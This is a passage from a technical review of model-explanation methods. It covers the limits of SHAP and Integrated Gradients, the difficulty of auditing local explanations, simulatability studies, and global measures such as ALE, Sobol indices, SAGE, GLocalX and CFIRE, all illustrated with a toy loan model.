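The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around $x$ and the baseline puts some probability outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. One training example outside it is enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour the user wants to test near $x$ with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Networks built from the $\max(0,\cdot)$ step, like the small loan network, can do this if they are large enough. The three yes/no loan questions do not meet the first assumption because they are not continuous, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof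 extends to discrete features with more than a few values.

They treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about what happens when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$, for example that the output rises or that it falls. After seeing the attribution, the user rejects the first hypothesis with some probability. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, for the least favourable model that satisfies it. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, for the least favourable model that satisfies the second. For any complete and linear method, and any way of using its scores,

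$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "it rises" achieves 1 + 0 = 1. So nobody can guarantee that the attribution will do better than a guess that ignores the model.

An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose a lender's score depends only on the length of a credit history, reference applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 20 years, and this applicant has 10. Model A's score rises between 9 and 11 years, model B's falls, and both equal 0.5 at 10 years. The scores outside that range can take any values, so they can be lowered until each model averages 0.3. Both models then have an attribution of 0.2, which is 0.5 minus 0.3. Any test that uses only the attribution must therefore reject "it rises" with the same probability $t$ for both. The test is right about A with probability $1-t$ and about B with probability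 $t$, which always sum to 1. Changing a model's scores outside that range can also give it any other attribution, so models that behave identically near the applicant can get very different attributions.

A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect on the output. Researchers do draw such conclusions. For example, in an analysis of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' overall survival. The plain gradient is safer for predicting the effect of small enough changes to a feature, because it depends only on the model's behaviour close to $x$. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail however small the changes are.

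The theorem concerns worst-case models, so it does not show how often the scores mislead. One example is the family of curves $ax^2-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the output explained at $x=1$. If the baseline values are −0.8 and 0.8, equally often, the attribution is $0.36a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. Their signs disagree for about 31% of the curves. Bilodeau and colleagues put the rate between a quarter and a half for a similar family of curves, although that seems to require a baseline centred near zero. If every baseline value is 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the curves, because a baseline close to the input makes the score behave more like a slope.

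### Do trained networks behave this way?

Trained networks might be easier to explain than the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular data sets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). They trained ten networks on each data set, from different random starts, and explained 20 test examples per network.

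To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the model's output at 20 points. For the recourse task, they checked whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and for the spurious-feature task, whether changing the feature moved the output more than 80% of comparable changes did. They then tried to answer both questions from the attribution alone, using its sign and size for recourse and only its size for spurious features, with 40 cut-offs.

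SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The local methods LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks for tabular data can be fairly simple, so a local slope is more informative about them.

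The tabular results are more worrying than the image results, because credit data are a typical use for SHAP. The image test was unusually demanding because it covered single pixels, ten per image, while most people who explain images score whole patches. The researchers also drew LIME's samples close to the input, an advantage it often lacks in practice. With its wide default setting, LIME might have done worse.

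Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that someone who can state the question precisely should answer it by querying the model. For the loan applicant, one extra query with a short history settles whether history matters. With a continuous feature, a finite number of queries could miss a narrow spike, so some limit on the model's steepness is necessary. If the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, a bump of height $\varepsilon$ must have a certain width, and random queries will eventually land on it. For a range of width $\delta$, they show that $n$ random queries never report an effect where there is none, and detect a real one with probability

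$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For 10 pixels where a watermark might appear, a chance above 90% is estimated to take roughly 20,000 queries. The impossibility proof for SHAP still holds for models that obey the same limit on steepness.

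### Does SHAP answer a different question?

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, reply that these tests rest on a misunderstanding of SHAP scores. In their view, a score measures how far a feature's value moves the output above or below its average, so it should not be tested as a slope. In their example, $\cos(2\pi x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$ with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the first feature's score is zero at $x_1=\tfrac14$ only because the cosine crosses its average there. Anyone who wants to know whether the model uses $x_1$ should look at its score over many inputs.

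They also correctly point out that all of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests become easy with SHAP scores for a whole line of inputs, produced by varying one feature while the others stay fixed. But the tests can then be answered without any attribution. By completeness, the scores at each input add up to the output minus a constant, so the scores along the line reproduce the outputs, and those outputs are enough to answer the question.

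Looking only at the score of the feature being changed can still mislead. If the loan applicant's history changes from long to short, the history score falls from 0.25 to −0.25, but the output stays at 1. The income score rises from 0 to 0.5, and the debt score stays at 0.75.

This happens because income and history interact, and Enouen and Liu agree that interactions are SHAP's real weakness. They prove that SHAP scores are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if none of the models contain interactions. As a check, they suggest training a generalised additive model, which is a sum of one-feature curves, on the same data. If this model is as accurate as the black box, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy for that data set.

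On bicycle-rental data, the additive model left 17.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 6.59% for a neural network and 6.23% for a model with 20 terms of up to three features each. Much of the difference comes from the hour of the day, which affects demand differently on working days and days off. The loan model would fail the same check, since the best additive fit leaves half of the variation in its decisions unexplained.

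### What the reader already knows about the model

The theorem also assumes that the user knows almost nothing about the model except that it is flexible. With better background knowledge, a single explanation can reveal far more. Three yes/no questions allow 256 different approve-or-refuse rules, and 128 of them approve the loan applicant. Of those 128, only the loan model itself produces the SHAP scores 0, 0.75 and 0.25 when all rows are equally likely. An auditor who knows that the lender only approves or refuses could work out the whole rule from this one explanation. If the lender might use graded scores, the second lender's formula fits equally well, and the auditor can't tell whether history matters.

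Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, build a definition on this dependence. They begin with a class $\mathcal F$ of models that the user considers possible. The output at $x$ narrows it to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$, and the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. They call the explanation informative if

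$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}),$$

where $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels on $n$ points.

The definition requires lower complexity because the user may learn nothing from ruling out a few models. A decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at $x$ rules out only the trees that split exactly at $x$, and the remaining trees can do practically anything. The definition also excludes explanations that merely repeat the output, which are always faithful but rule out no models.

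By this standard, SHAP scores and anchors are informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative about those with small slopes and curvature. So the methods that did better in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments also depend on the model being simple, and anchors are limited even though the impossibility theorem doesn't cover them. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable nearby. This seems too strong for practice, because training doesn't pick arbitrary functions, and local methods did beat guessing on some tables. But a reader can't tell from a single explanation whether it is one of the good cases.

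As a remedy, the same group proposed a year later that providers say which conclusions an explanation supports (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). In one example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease and sees that a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age. A plot shows that other patients' age scores rise with age, so the doctor may infer that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. That inference can be wrong because the other features' scores can change with age as well. For one patient in their data, similar patients' age scores rose with age while the model's prediction for that patient fell.

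Their card for SHAP covers a region around the patient that contains the 50 nearest neighbours. For each patient in the region, the provider varies age with everything else fixed, and the card shows the smallest and largest changes in the prediction. A narrow band between the two supports the doctor's reading within that region, and a wide band counts against it. The band justifies the conclusion, rather than the SHAP scores, because it comes from querying the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

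They also made a card for a decision tree that predicts credit risk on German data. The card's advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 marks. This advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing doesn't affect it, but a change of job might.

Correlated features also cause a problem when a developer retrains a model, because the new model can be equally good but rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in that case. An applicant could get a different list of reasons after a routine update, even if the new model is just as accurate.

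### Checking explanations that someone else supplies

A provider who controls both the model and the explanation method can bias its explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked how much data outsiders need to check whether the explanations match the model. Their auditor receives $n$ randomly drawn inputs, each with the model's decision and the provider's explanation, and can't choose inputs to query. A group of applicants might collect similar data by pooling the letters they got from a lender.

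They define a local explanation at $x$ as a pair $(R_x,g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region around $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that is supposed to imitate the model $f$ within it. For an anchor, $R_x$ contains the inputs that satisfy the rule, and $g_x$ always gives the same answer. For LIME and gradients, $g_x$ is linear and the region is implicit. SHAP falls outside this framework, because it supplies neither a region nor a classifier. The local loss is the share of the region on which the explanation is wrong:

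$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[g_x(x')\ne f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

The local mass is the share of all inputs that fall in $R_x$, and the locality $\lambda$ is the smallest local mass over all inputs. For anchors, local loss is one minus precision, and local mass is coverage. For example, the loan rule "low debt, so approve" has a local loss of 1/4 and a local mass of 1/2.

The auditor chooses a tolerance $\gamma$ and tries to estimate the share of inputs whose explanation has a local loss of at least $\gamma$. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the acceptable relative error in $\gamma$, $\varepsilon_2$ the acceptable error in the estimated share, and $\varepsilon$ the larger of the two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditor there is a model, with explanations as simple as anchors, on which the auditor fails at least a third of the time if

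$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. They also describe an auditor who succeeds with a number of inputs of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. This auditor splits the data in two and uses one half to check the explanations given for the other. For small tolerances both bounds grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so halving the smallest region about doubles the data required.

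Only inputs inside $R_x$ provide evidence about the explanation at $x$. In the loan example, about 250 of the 1,000 logged applicants satisfy "high income and low debt". A rule with 1.1% coverage, the lowest average in Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of anchors, would apply to about 11. Combining weak evidence from many regions cannot always make up for having few inputs in each, because the proof of the lower bound uses models for which fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ inputs per region give no information.

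Regions can be far smaller than this in high dimensions. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's example, inputs with $d$ features are equally likely to lie on each of three concentric spheres, with radii slightly below 1, exactly 1 and slightly above 1. The model outputs −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that applies to a ball around that point is either wrong on at least 1/6 of its region or applies to at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. This is because a flat boundary can separate the outer sphere from the middle one only over a small cap, which contains a tiny share of the sphere in high dimensions.

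With three features, a region where the explanation is accurate can contain at most one input in nine. With 20 features, the limit is $3^{-19}$, or about one input in 1.16 billion, so an auditor would need at least 11.6 billion random inputs to expect ten inside the region. Yet the model's complete rule is to output −1 at distance 1 from the centre and +1 at the other two distances. The model is simple, but its explanations are hard to check because they have to be local and linear.

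This is an artificial distribution, and the evidence for similar problems in practice is weaker. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of images to be extremely local, but they infer this from the appearance of published examples and did not measure it. They think anchors can be checked on tabular data with few features.

The bounds also assume that the auditor cannot choose inputs. An auditor who knows the region and can query at will can generate inputs inside it and estimate the local loss directly, however small the region is. As with fidelity, 59 agreements out of 59 are enough to show with 95% confidence that the local loss is at most 5%.

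Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing that test is necessary for trust but not sufficient. A lender who wanted to hide the role of income could give the loan applicant the anchor "low debt and long history", which is perfectly precise but omits income.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

An accurate explanation doesn't help a reader who draws the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers therefore measure simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. As *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) summarises, Hase and Bansal (2020) had people predict outputs first without explanations and then with them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes their two versions of the task. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the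 output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and the explanation, and then predict the output for a changed input.

Counterfactual simulation resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' test, but with a person replacing the mathematical rule. Hase and Bansal found clear benefits in only a few cases, including LIME on tabular data. But the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study predicted slightly worse with LIME than without it.

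People also commonly use explanations to detect a model's reliance on a spurious cue. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained models to depend on such cues and then tested whether explanations exposed them. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. LIME did expose the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting", but any reader can recognise that word as irrelevant to religion. When an explanation highlights a patch of background, the viewer can't tell from the highlight that blur is the problem.

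Because studies with people are slow, some researchers now use language models as the predictors. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini predicted how other language models would answer changed questions. Among attribution-based explanations, those that pointed to whole sentences helped most. Rewriting the top-ranked evidence as fluent prose produced only very small gains, so an explanation that reads well is not necessarily more helpful. These results may not hold for people, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can make predictions without using the explanation, in which case a correct prediction is little evidence that the explanation was good.

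*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence from people. In this online experiment, a simulated AI classified each time series by the peaks and troughs in one region, and the researchers varied how correctly the explanations pointed to that region. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, participants predicted the AI's decisions at close to chance. The experiment can't show whether these explanations were merely uninformative or drew attention to the wrong place. The researchers also conclude that a more correct explanation does not necessarily help people predict better.

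More participants could state the AI's rule after seeing fully correct explanations than after seeing degraded ones. But some who predicted the AI's decisions accurately described the rule wrongly, even though it was simple enough to learn in one short session. An auditor who has to write down how a model behaves therefore needs more than a high score on a prediction task.

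## Which numbers describe the whole network, and what do they leave out?

In the 2018 LORE paper, Guidotti and colleagues wrote that only a few global explanation methods work on any kind of model, and they cited two. Most of the global methods they knew of use a readable classifier to imitate one type of model, such as neural networks or ensembles of trees. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues likewise wrote in *GLocalX* (2021) that most local methods only need to query the model, while global ones may depend on its type. They knew of no earlier framework that merged local explanations into a global one. In *CFIRE* (2025), Müller, Toborek and colleagues compared a newer method that does this with two others, one of which handles only two-class problems.

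These remarks come from researchers proposing new methods, and none is based on a count. They also depend on how one classifies older methods such as TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik tested on neural networks although it only needs to query the model.

The remarks also concern readable imitations of a model, and numbers about whole models are much easier to find. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, list studies from 1997 onwards that added noise to a neural network's inputs to see which mattered. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats global, model-agnostic importance measures as an established family. Numbers attached to statements that people can read and test seem to be scarce. In *Unpacking black-box models*, Zewe (2022) reported that Ribeiro, who worked on both LIME and anchors, called the step from local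 explanations to global understanding a big gap in the literature.

### Scrambling one input at a time

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one input stops carrying information. The investigator shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's debt answer, for example, and queries the model again. Fisher and colleagues define a model's reliance on an input as a ratio of two average losses,

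$$\mathrm{MR}(f)=\frac{\text{expected loss with the input scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the input intact}}.$$

A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. They describe a value of 1 as no reliance, because the loss doesn't change.

That description is about accuracy, so it can mislead someone who wants to know what the model does. Suppose again that applicants repay exactly when they have a long credit history, so the loan model is wrong on two rows of eight. Scrambling history raises the model's error from 25% to 50%, so its reliance on history is 2. Scrambling income or debt leaves the error at 25%, so its reliance on each is 1. The model uses both income and debt, but they don't help it predict repayment.

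An auditor can avoid this by comparing the scrambled decisions with the model's original decisions. The original loss is then zero, so the ratio is undefined, but the share of decisions that change is still informative. For the loan model it is 25% for every input, because a random replacement differs from the original answer half the time and each answer affects the decision on half the rows. An auditor can estimate this share to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, by querying the model on 2,050 randomly drawn applicants before and after the replacement, however many inputs the model has.

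Correlated inputs make the number harder to interpret. In the pool where half of the applicants have both low debt and a long history and the other half have neither, shuffling debt still changes 25% of decisions, because it creates applicants who have only one of the two. The pool contains no such applicants. A conditional version redraws each person's debt only from people with the same income and history. That changes nothing, so debt scores 0%. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* reports that inputs are usually highly correlated, and that marginal measures, such as shuffling, often differ drastically from conditional ones when they are. Income scores 0% under both versions because debt and history always agree in this pool, so it makes no difference which one the model uses.

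Someone who has only a log of decisions from this pool also can't tell how much the model relies on debt. "Approve low debt", "approve long history" and the loan model all fit the log perfectly, but scrambling debt would change 50%, 0% and 25% of their decisions respectively. Fisher and colleagues suggest reporting the range of reliance across models that fit about equally well. They fitted a flexible class of models to the published scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors. Their argument assumes that at least one well-fitting model in the class relies on those factors as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. They say that computing the range for classes such as neural networks remains an open problem.

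### Average curves

Importance scores have no direction. A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes as one input changes. As Apley (2016) explains in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, the curve for input $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(x_j)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_j,X_{\setminus j})\bigr],$$

where $X_{\setminus j}$ stands for all the other inputs. To estimate it, the investigator gives every person in the data the same value $x_j$, leaves their other answers alone, averages the outputs, and repeats this for the next value.

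Apley's objection is that this procedure queries the model on people who could not exist. Suppose a lender's inputs are income $x_1$ and spending $x_2$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two are never more than 0.2 apart for any real applicant. The lender's score is

$$f=x_1+10\max(0,|x_1-x_2|-0.2),$$

which equals income for everyone in the data. If spending is evenly spread, the partial dependence curve is 3.2 at income 0, 1.4 at income 0.5 and 4.2 at income 1. It suggests that middling incomes do worst, and this comes entirely from queries about people who earn nothing and spend a lot, or the reverse.

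Averaging instead over only the people whose income is near $x_1$ gives a curve that mixes in the effects of whatever else varies with income. In the loan pool where debt and history coincide, the average decision rises from −1 to +1 between high debt and low debt. This is twice the effect of debt alone, because history changes at the same time.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages small changes instead of outputs:

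$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x_j)=\int_{z_0}^{x_j}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\,X_j=z\right]dz-\text{constant}.$$

In practice, the investigator divides the input's range into short intervals and queries the model twice for each person, once with the input at each end of that person's interval. The investigator averages the differences between the two outputs within each interval, then adds up these averages along the range. This requires only queries, not derivatives. It takes two queries per person, whereas partial dependence takes one per person for every point on the curve. For the lender above, ALE correctly gives a line that rises steadily by 1.

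ALE doesn't show how the model treats unusual applicants, which an auditor may need to know if people can submit false figures. It also loses its advantage over partial dependence for a yes/no question. The only possible step is from no to yes, so both methods average the same differences.

For the loan model, both curves rise by 1 from "no" to "yes" for debt and for history, and both are flat for income. Raising income from low to high increases the output by 2 for applicants with low debt and a short history, decreases it by 2 for those with high debt and a long history, and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The first two groups are the same size, so the average change is zero.

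Other plots show these cases separately. Individual conditional expectation plots, which Apley mentions as an alternative, draw a curve for each person, so the picture has as many lines as people. ALE can also plot the joint effect of two inputs beyond their separate effects. For the loan model, the two relevant pairs are income with debt and income with history, and adding their joint effects to the single-input curves reproduces every decision. But a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs. Apley doesn't expect people to plot effects of three or more inputs often, because these are hard to interpret.

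### Dividing up variation and accuracy

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input. They require independent inputs in their standard form. Each input gets two numbers:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid X_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},\qquad S_i^{\mathrm{tot}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid X_{\setminus i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

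The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the variation explained by knowing input $i$ alone. The total index is the share left unexplained by knowing every input except $i$.

For the loan model with equally likely rows, income has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5. Debt and history each have a first-order index of 0.25 and a total index of 0.5. Since income has no effect of its own, its total effect must come from interactions with the other inputs. The first-order indices add up to 0.5, so interactions account for the other half of the variation, which is the half that LIME's linear fit missed.

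The scrambling test also gives the total index, which is the average squared change in output after randomly replacing input $i$, divided by twice the output's variance. Approvals and refusals are 2 apart, so each changed decision adds a squared change of 4, and 25% of decisions change. The variance is 1, so the index is $4\times0.25/2=0.5$, twice the share of changed decisions.

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) divides up accuracy instead of variation. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, noticed that many existing measures look only at extreme cases. Removing one input at a time can make two strongly predictive but perfectly correlated inputs both look useless, because each covers for the other. Testing each input alone underestimates inputs that work only in combination. SAGE considers every set $S$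 of inputs, and measures the accuracy gained from knowing that set:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\bar f,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ is the true outcome, $\bar f$ is the model's average output, and $f_S$ is its average output given only the inputs in $S$. SAGE applies the Shapley formula to $v_f$ to score each input, and the scores add up to the model's total gain in accuracy over always predicting the average. Covert and colleagues show that each score also equals an input's SHAP value for the loss, averaged over all cases, but estimating the scores directly by sampling is much faster than explaining every case. Their algorithm gives confidence intervals as it runs and can stop once these are narrow enough.

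When squared error is measured against the loan model's own decisions, income scores 0.25, and debt and history score 0.375 each. If it is measured against actual repayment instead, and only applicants with a long history repay, income scores −0.25, debt −0.375 and history 0.625. The negative scores mean that the income and debt answers make the model's predictions worse on average. A developer can use this second set of scores to improve the model, while an auditor who wants to describe its behaviour needs the first.

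In its exact form, SAGE also gives perfectly correlated inputs equal scores, even if the model doesn't use one of them. Covert and colleagues' practical version fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, so the scores more closely reflect what the model uses. SHAP users face the same choice between conditional and marginal filling when they explain single predictions.

*iSAGE* (2023), which adapts SAGE to streams of data, notes that the exact values of importance scores and the differences between them are often hard to interpret. Whichever of the three questions is removed, the best possible imitation of the loan model from the remaining two is right 75% of the time, so income's lower score isn't a reason to drop that question first. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen which show more generally that satisfying the Shapley axioms doesn't make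 a score suitable for selecting features.

### Two different lenders with the same numbers

| Measure, with all eight rows equally likely | Income | Debt | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by a random replacement | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Rise in partial dependence or ALE from no to yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SAGE, with the model's own decisions as target | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

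Even together, these numbers don't determine the lender's rule. If another lender reversed the rule, using credit history when income is high and low debt otherwise, every entry in the table would stay the same. But the two lenders would make opposite decisions for the half of applicants whose debt and history answers differ.

The numbers do narrow down what the model can be. For example, they rule out a lender who ignores income, and they show that some inputs interact. They don't show which inputs interact or in what direction. Investigators could add indices for pairs of inputs, but here those are also the same for both lenders, because a variance has no sign. The two-input ALE plots would distinguish the two lenders.

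### Summaries of many local explanations

Another way to describe the whole network is to explain many single cases and summarise the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin included such a method, SP-LIME (submodular pick LIME), in their paper on LIME. It computes LIME weights for many inputs, uses them to give each feature an overall importance, and then picks a few cases for a person to read. It picks these one at a time, each time choosing the case whose explanation adds the greatest total importance from features not yet shown.

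SP-LIME's result can only be as good as the explanations it selects from. With equal weights on all rows, LIME gives every loan applicant the same scores of 0.5 for debt, 0.5 for history and 0 for income. SP-LIME then needs only one case, and a reader would conclude from it that income is irrelevant. With a very narrow neighbourhood, SP-LIME would need two cases, such as a high earner with low debt and a short history, and a low earner with high debt and a long history. The first explanation would show income and debt, and the second income and history. An attentive reader might guess the rule from these two, but the method does not test that guess.

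SHAP users commonly average over many inputs instead, ranking features by their mean absolute SHAP value. For the loan model, this gives 0.25 for income and 0.5 each for debt and history, so income ranks last even though it selects the rule. Income's SHAP value is zero for every applicant whose debt and history answers agree, and 0.5 or −0.5 for the others.

The reversed lender gets the same averages as the loan model, but their individual SHAP values differ. Debt's value has a size of 0.75 for the loan model's high earners and 0.25 for its low earners, and these sizes are swapped for the reversed lender. Setzu and colleagues make a related complaint about global accounts that combine local importance scores. They say the result is "just a set of numbers", which can't replace the black box or express its logic.

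### Merging local rules

Rules can stand in for a model, so their fidelity is measurable. GLocalX begins with a local rule for each of many cases, usually from LORE, and merges them in stages:

1. Find the two rule sets that cover the most similar groups of cases.
2. Where their rules agree on the outcome, join them into a more general rule. Where they conflict, cut back the less faithful one.
3. Keep the merged set only if it does at least as well on a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules.
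4. Repeat until no merger passes, then discard the rules with the lowest fidelity.

An input that matches no remaining rule gets the majority answer. If several rules match and give different answers, the most accurate one determines the answer. Setzu and colleagues measured fidelity on held-out data for several types of black box, and their results for neural networks follow.

| Method | Census income: fidelity | Rules | COMPAS data: fidelity | Rules |
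|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 91.2% | 5 | 75.9% | 3 |
| Shallow decision tree | 90.8% | 28 | 78.0% | 30 |
| CPAR, a rule learner | 92.9% | 100 | 82.1% | 69 |
| Full decision tree | 91.7% | 1,068 | 78.9% | 1,014 |
| All local rules, unmerged | 88.0% | 6,838 | 62.7% | 1,515 |

The short rule sets are impressive on the census data. On the COMPAS data, three rules don't match the network's answer for about a quarter of people, but over 1,000 rules from a full tree still don't match it for a fifth, so having few rules explains only part of the mismatch. Across all eight combinations of data and black box, GLocalX had fidelity between 75.9% and 91.2% with 2 to 26 rules. Its fidelity was higher than that of the shallow tree, which learned directly from the black box's answers, in four combinations and lower in four. This suggests that GLocalX's main advantage is fewer rules, and that building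 global rules from local explanations doesn't by itself make them more faithful.

The last row of the table shows that, in every combination, putting all the local rules together without merging them gave fidelity 1 to 21 percentage points lower than merging them. Rules that are each reasonable near one case can be a poor guide when applied to all cases.

### What merging loses

Joining rules can remove an interaction between features. "High income and low debt, so approve" and "low debt and long history, so approve" are both perfectly precise for the loan model. GLocalX joins rules by keeping only the features that both mention, which leaves "low debt, so approve", a rule that is right for three out of four low-debt applicants. Joining the matching refusal rules in the same way gives "high debt, so refuse". The two joined rules have 75% fidelity and don't mention income, whereas four rules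 of two conditions each would describe the model perfectly. Whether GLocalX would accept these mergers depends on how its score weighs fidelity against length.

Cutting can leave gaps because it trims each feature separately, so it can remove far more than the overlap between two rules. In Setzu and colleagues' worked example, one rule refuses unemployed people aged 25 or over who ask for at least 10,000, and a less faithful one approves managers aged 20 or over who ask for more than 8,000. These rules never conflict, since nobody in the example is both unemployed and a manager. But the cut still reduces the second rule to managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000. A 40-year-old manager who asks for 20,000 then no longer matches either rule and gets the majority answer.

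Merging also leaves some conflicts between rules. Setzu and colleagues print six rules for a random forest trained on the COMPAS data, with 86% fidelity. One predicts no reoffending for men under 45 with at least four prior offences. Another predicts reoffending for anyone whose past time in prison is below 8. A 30-year-old man with five prior offences and a prison time of 2 matches both. The rule set's prediction for him depends on the accuracy of each rule, which isn't printed beside the rules. The 86% fidelity applies to the whole list combined with the procedure for settling conflicts, not to each rule read on its own.

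Müller and colleagues' CFIRE avoids some of these problems by starting from attribution scores. For each output class, it finds sets of features that are often important together. It draws the smallest box around the relevant cases for each set, and splits the box if it contains too many cases from other classes. It then picks boxes one at a time until they cover the sampled cases. Finding the shortest rule set that fits every sampled decision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and CFIRE only approximates it.

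A test of CFIRE covered 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 data sets. Rule sets averaged between 3 and 35 terms, where a term is one combination of conditions. The average F1 score against the networks' outputs, which penalises both wrong answers and missing ones, ranged from 0.41 to 0.96 across data sets. A collection of anchors with no limit on its size scored higher on eight of the 14 data sets, but needed 2.2 times as many terms on average. With the same budget as CFIRE, anchors failed on 564 of the 700 networks, while CFIRE failed on 13. A failure meant that some class had no rule or that the rules were no more precise than chance.

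The disagreement between local methods carries over to the global rules. One of the networks predicts whether people will give blood. Starting from LIME, CFIRE described the non-donors by the amount of blood they had given before. Starting from Integrated Gradients, it described them by how recently they had given and how long ago they had first given. The two rule sets had almost the same F1 scores, 0.899 and 0.895. An auditor who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the other existed. Müller and colleagues pick whichever local method gives the most accurate rules. That is sensible for prediction, but when the scores are this close, higher accuracy gives little reason to believe that the chosen rules contain the features the network uses. Integrated Gradients also needs white-box access, so only the LIME and Kernel SHAP versions of CFIRE can work with queries alone.

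The sample can also miss some regions entirely. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen cases include nobody from it. CFIRE's boxes never extend beyond the cases it has seen, so such a group would often match no rule. GLocalX gives uncovered inputs the majority answer, which hides the gap from anyone who looks only at the predictions. When Setzu and colleagues gave GLocalX random subsets of the local rules, as few as 1% of them in some runs, fidelity varied only slightly. The method can therefore work with less computation, but the result also shows how little average fidelity depends on the rarer cases.

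### Testing a general claim about explanations

*ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) formalises the generalisations people make from a few local explanations. In a film review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.479, and a reader might infer that strongly positive words always count heavily. ExSum (explanation summary) turns this inference into a rule with two functions. The first, $a$, determines which words the rule applies to, and the second, $b$, gives the range in which their attribution scores should fall. Here the rule is that every word more positive than "memorable" scores between 0.479 and 1.

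Three numbers then describe the rule. For a randomly drawn word $U$ with attribution score $e(U)$, they are

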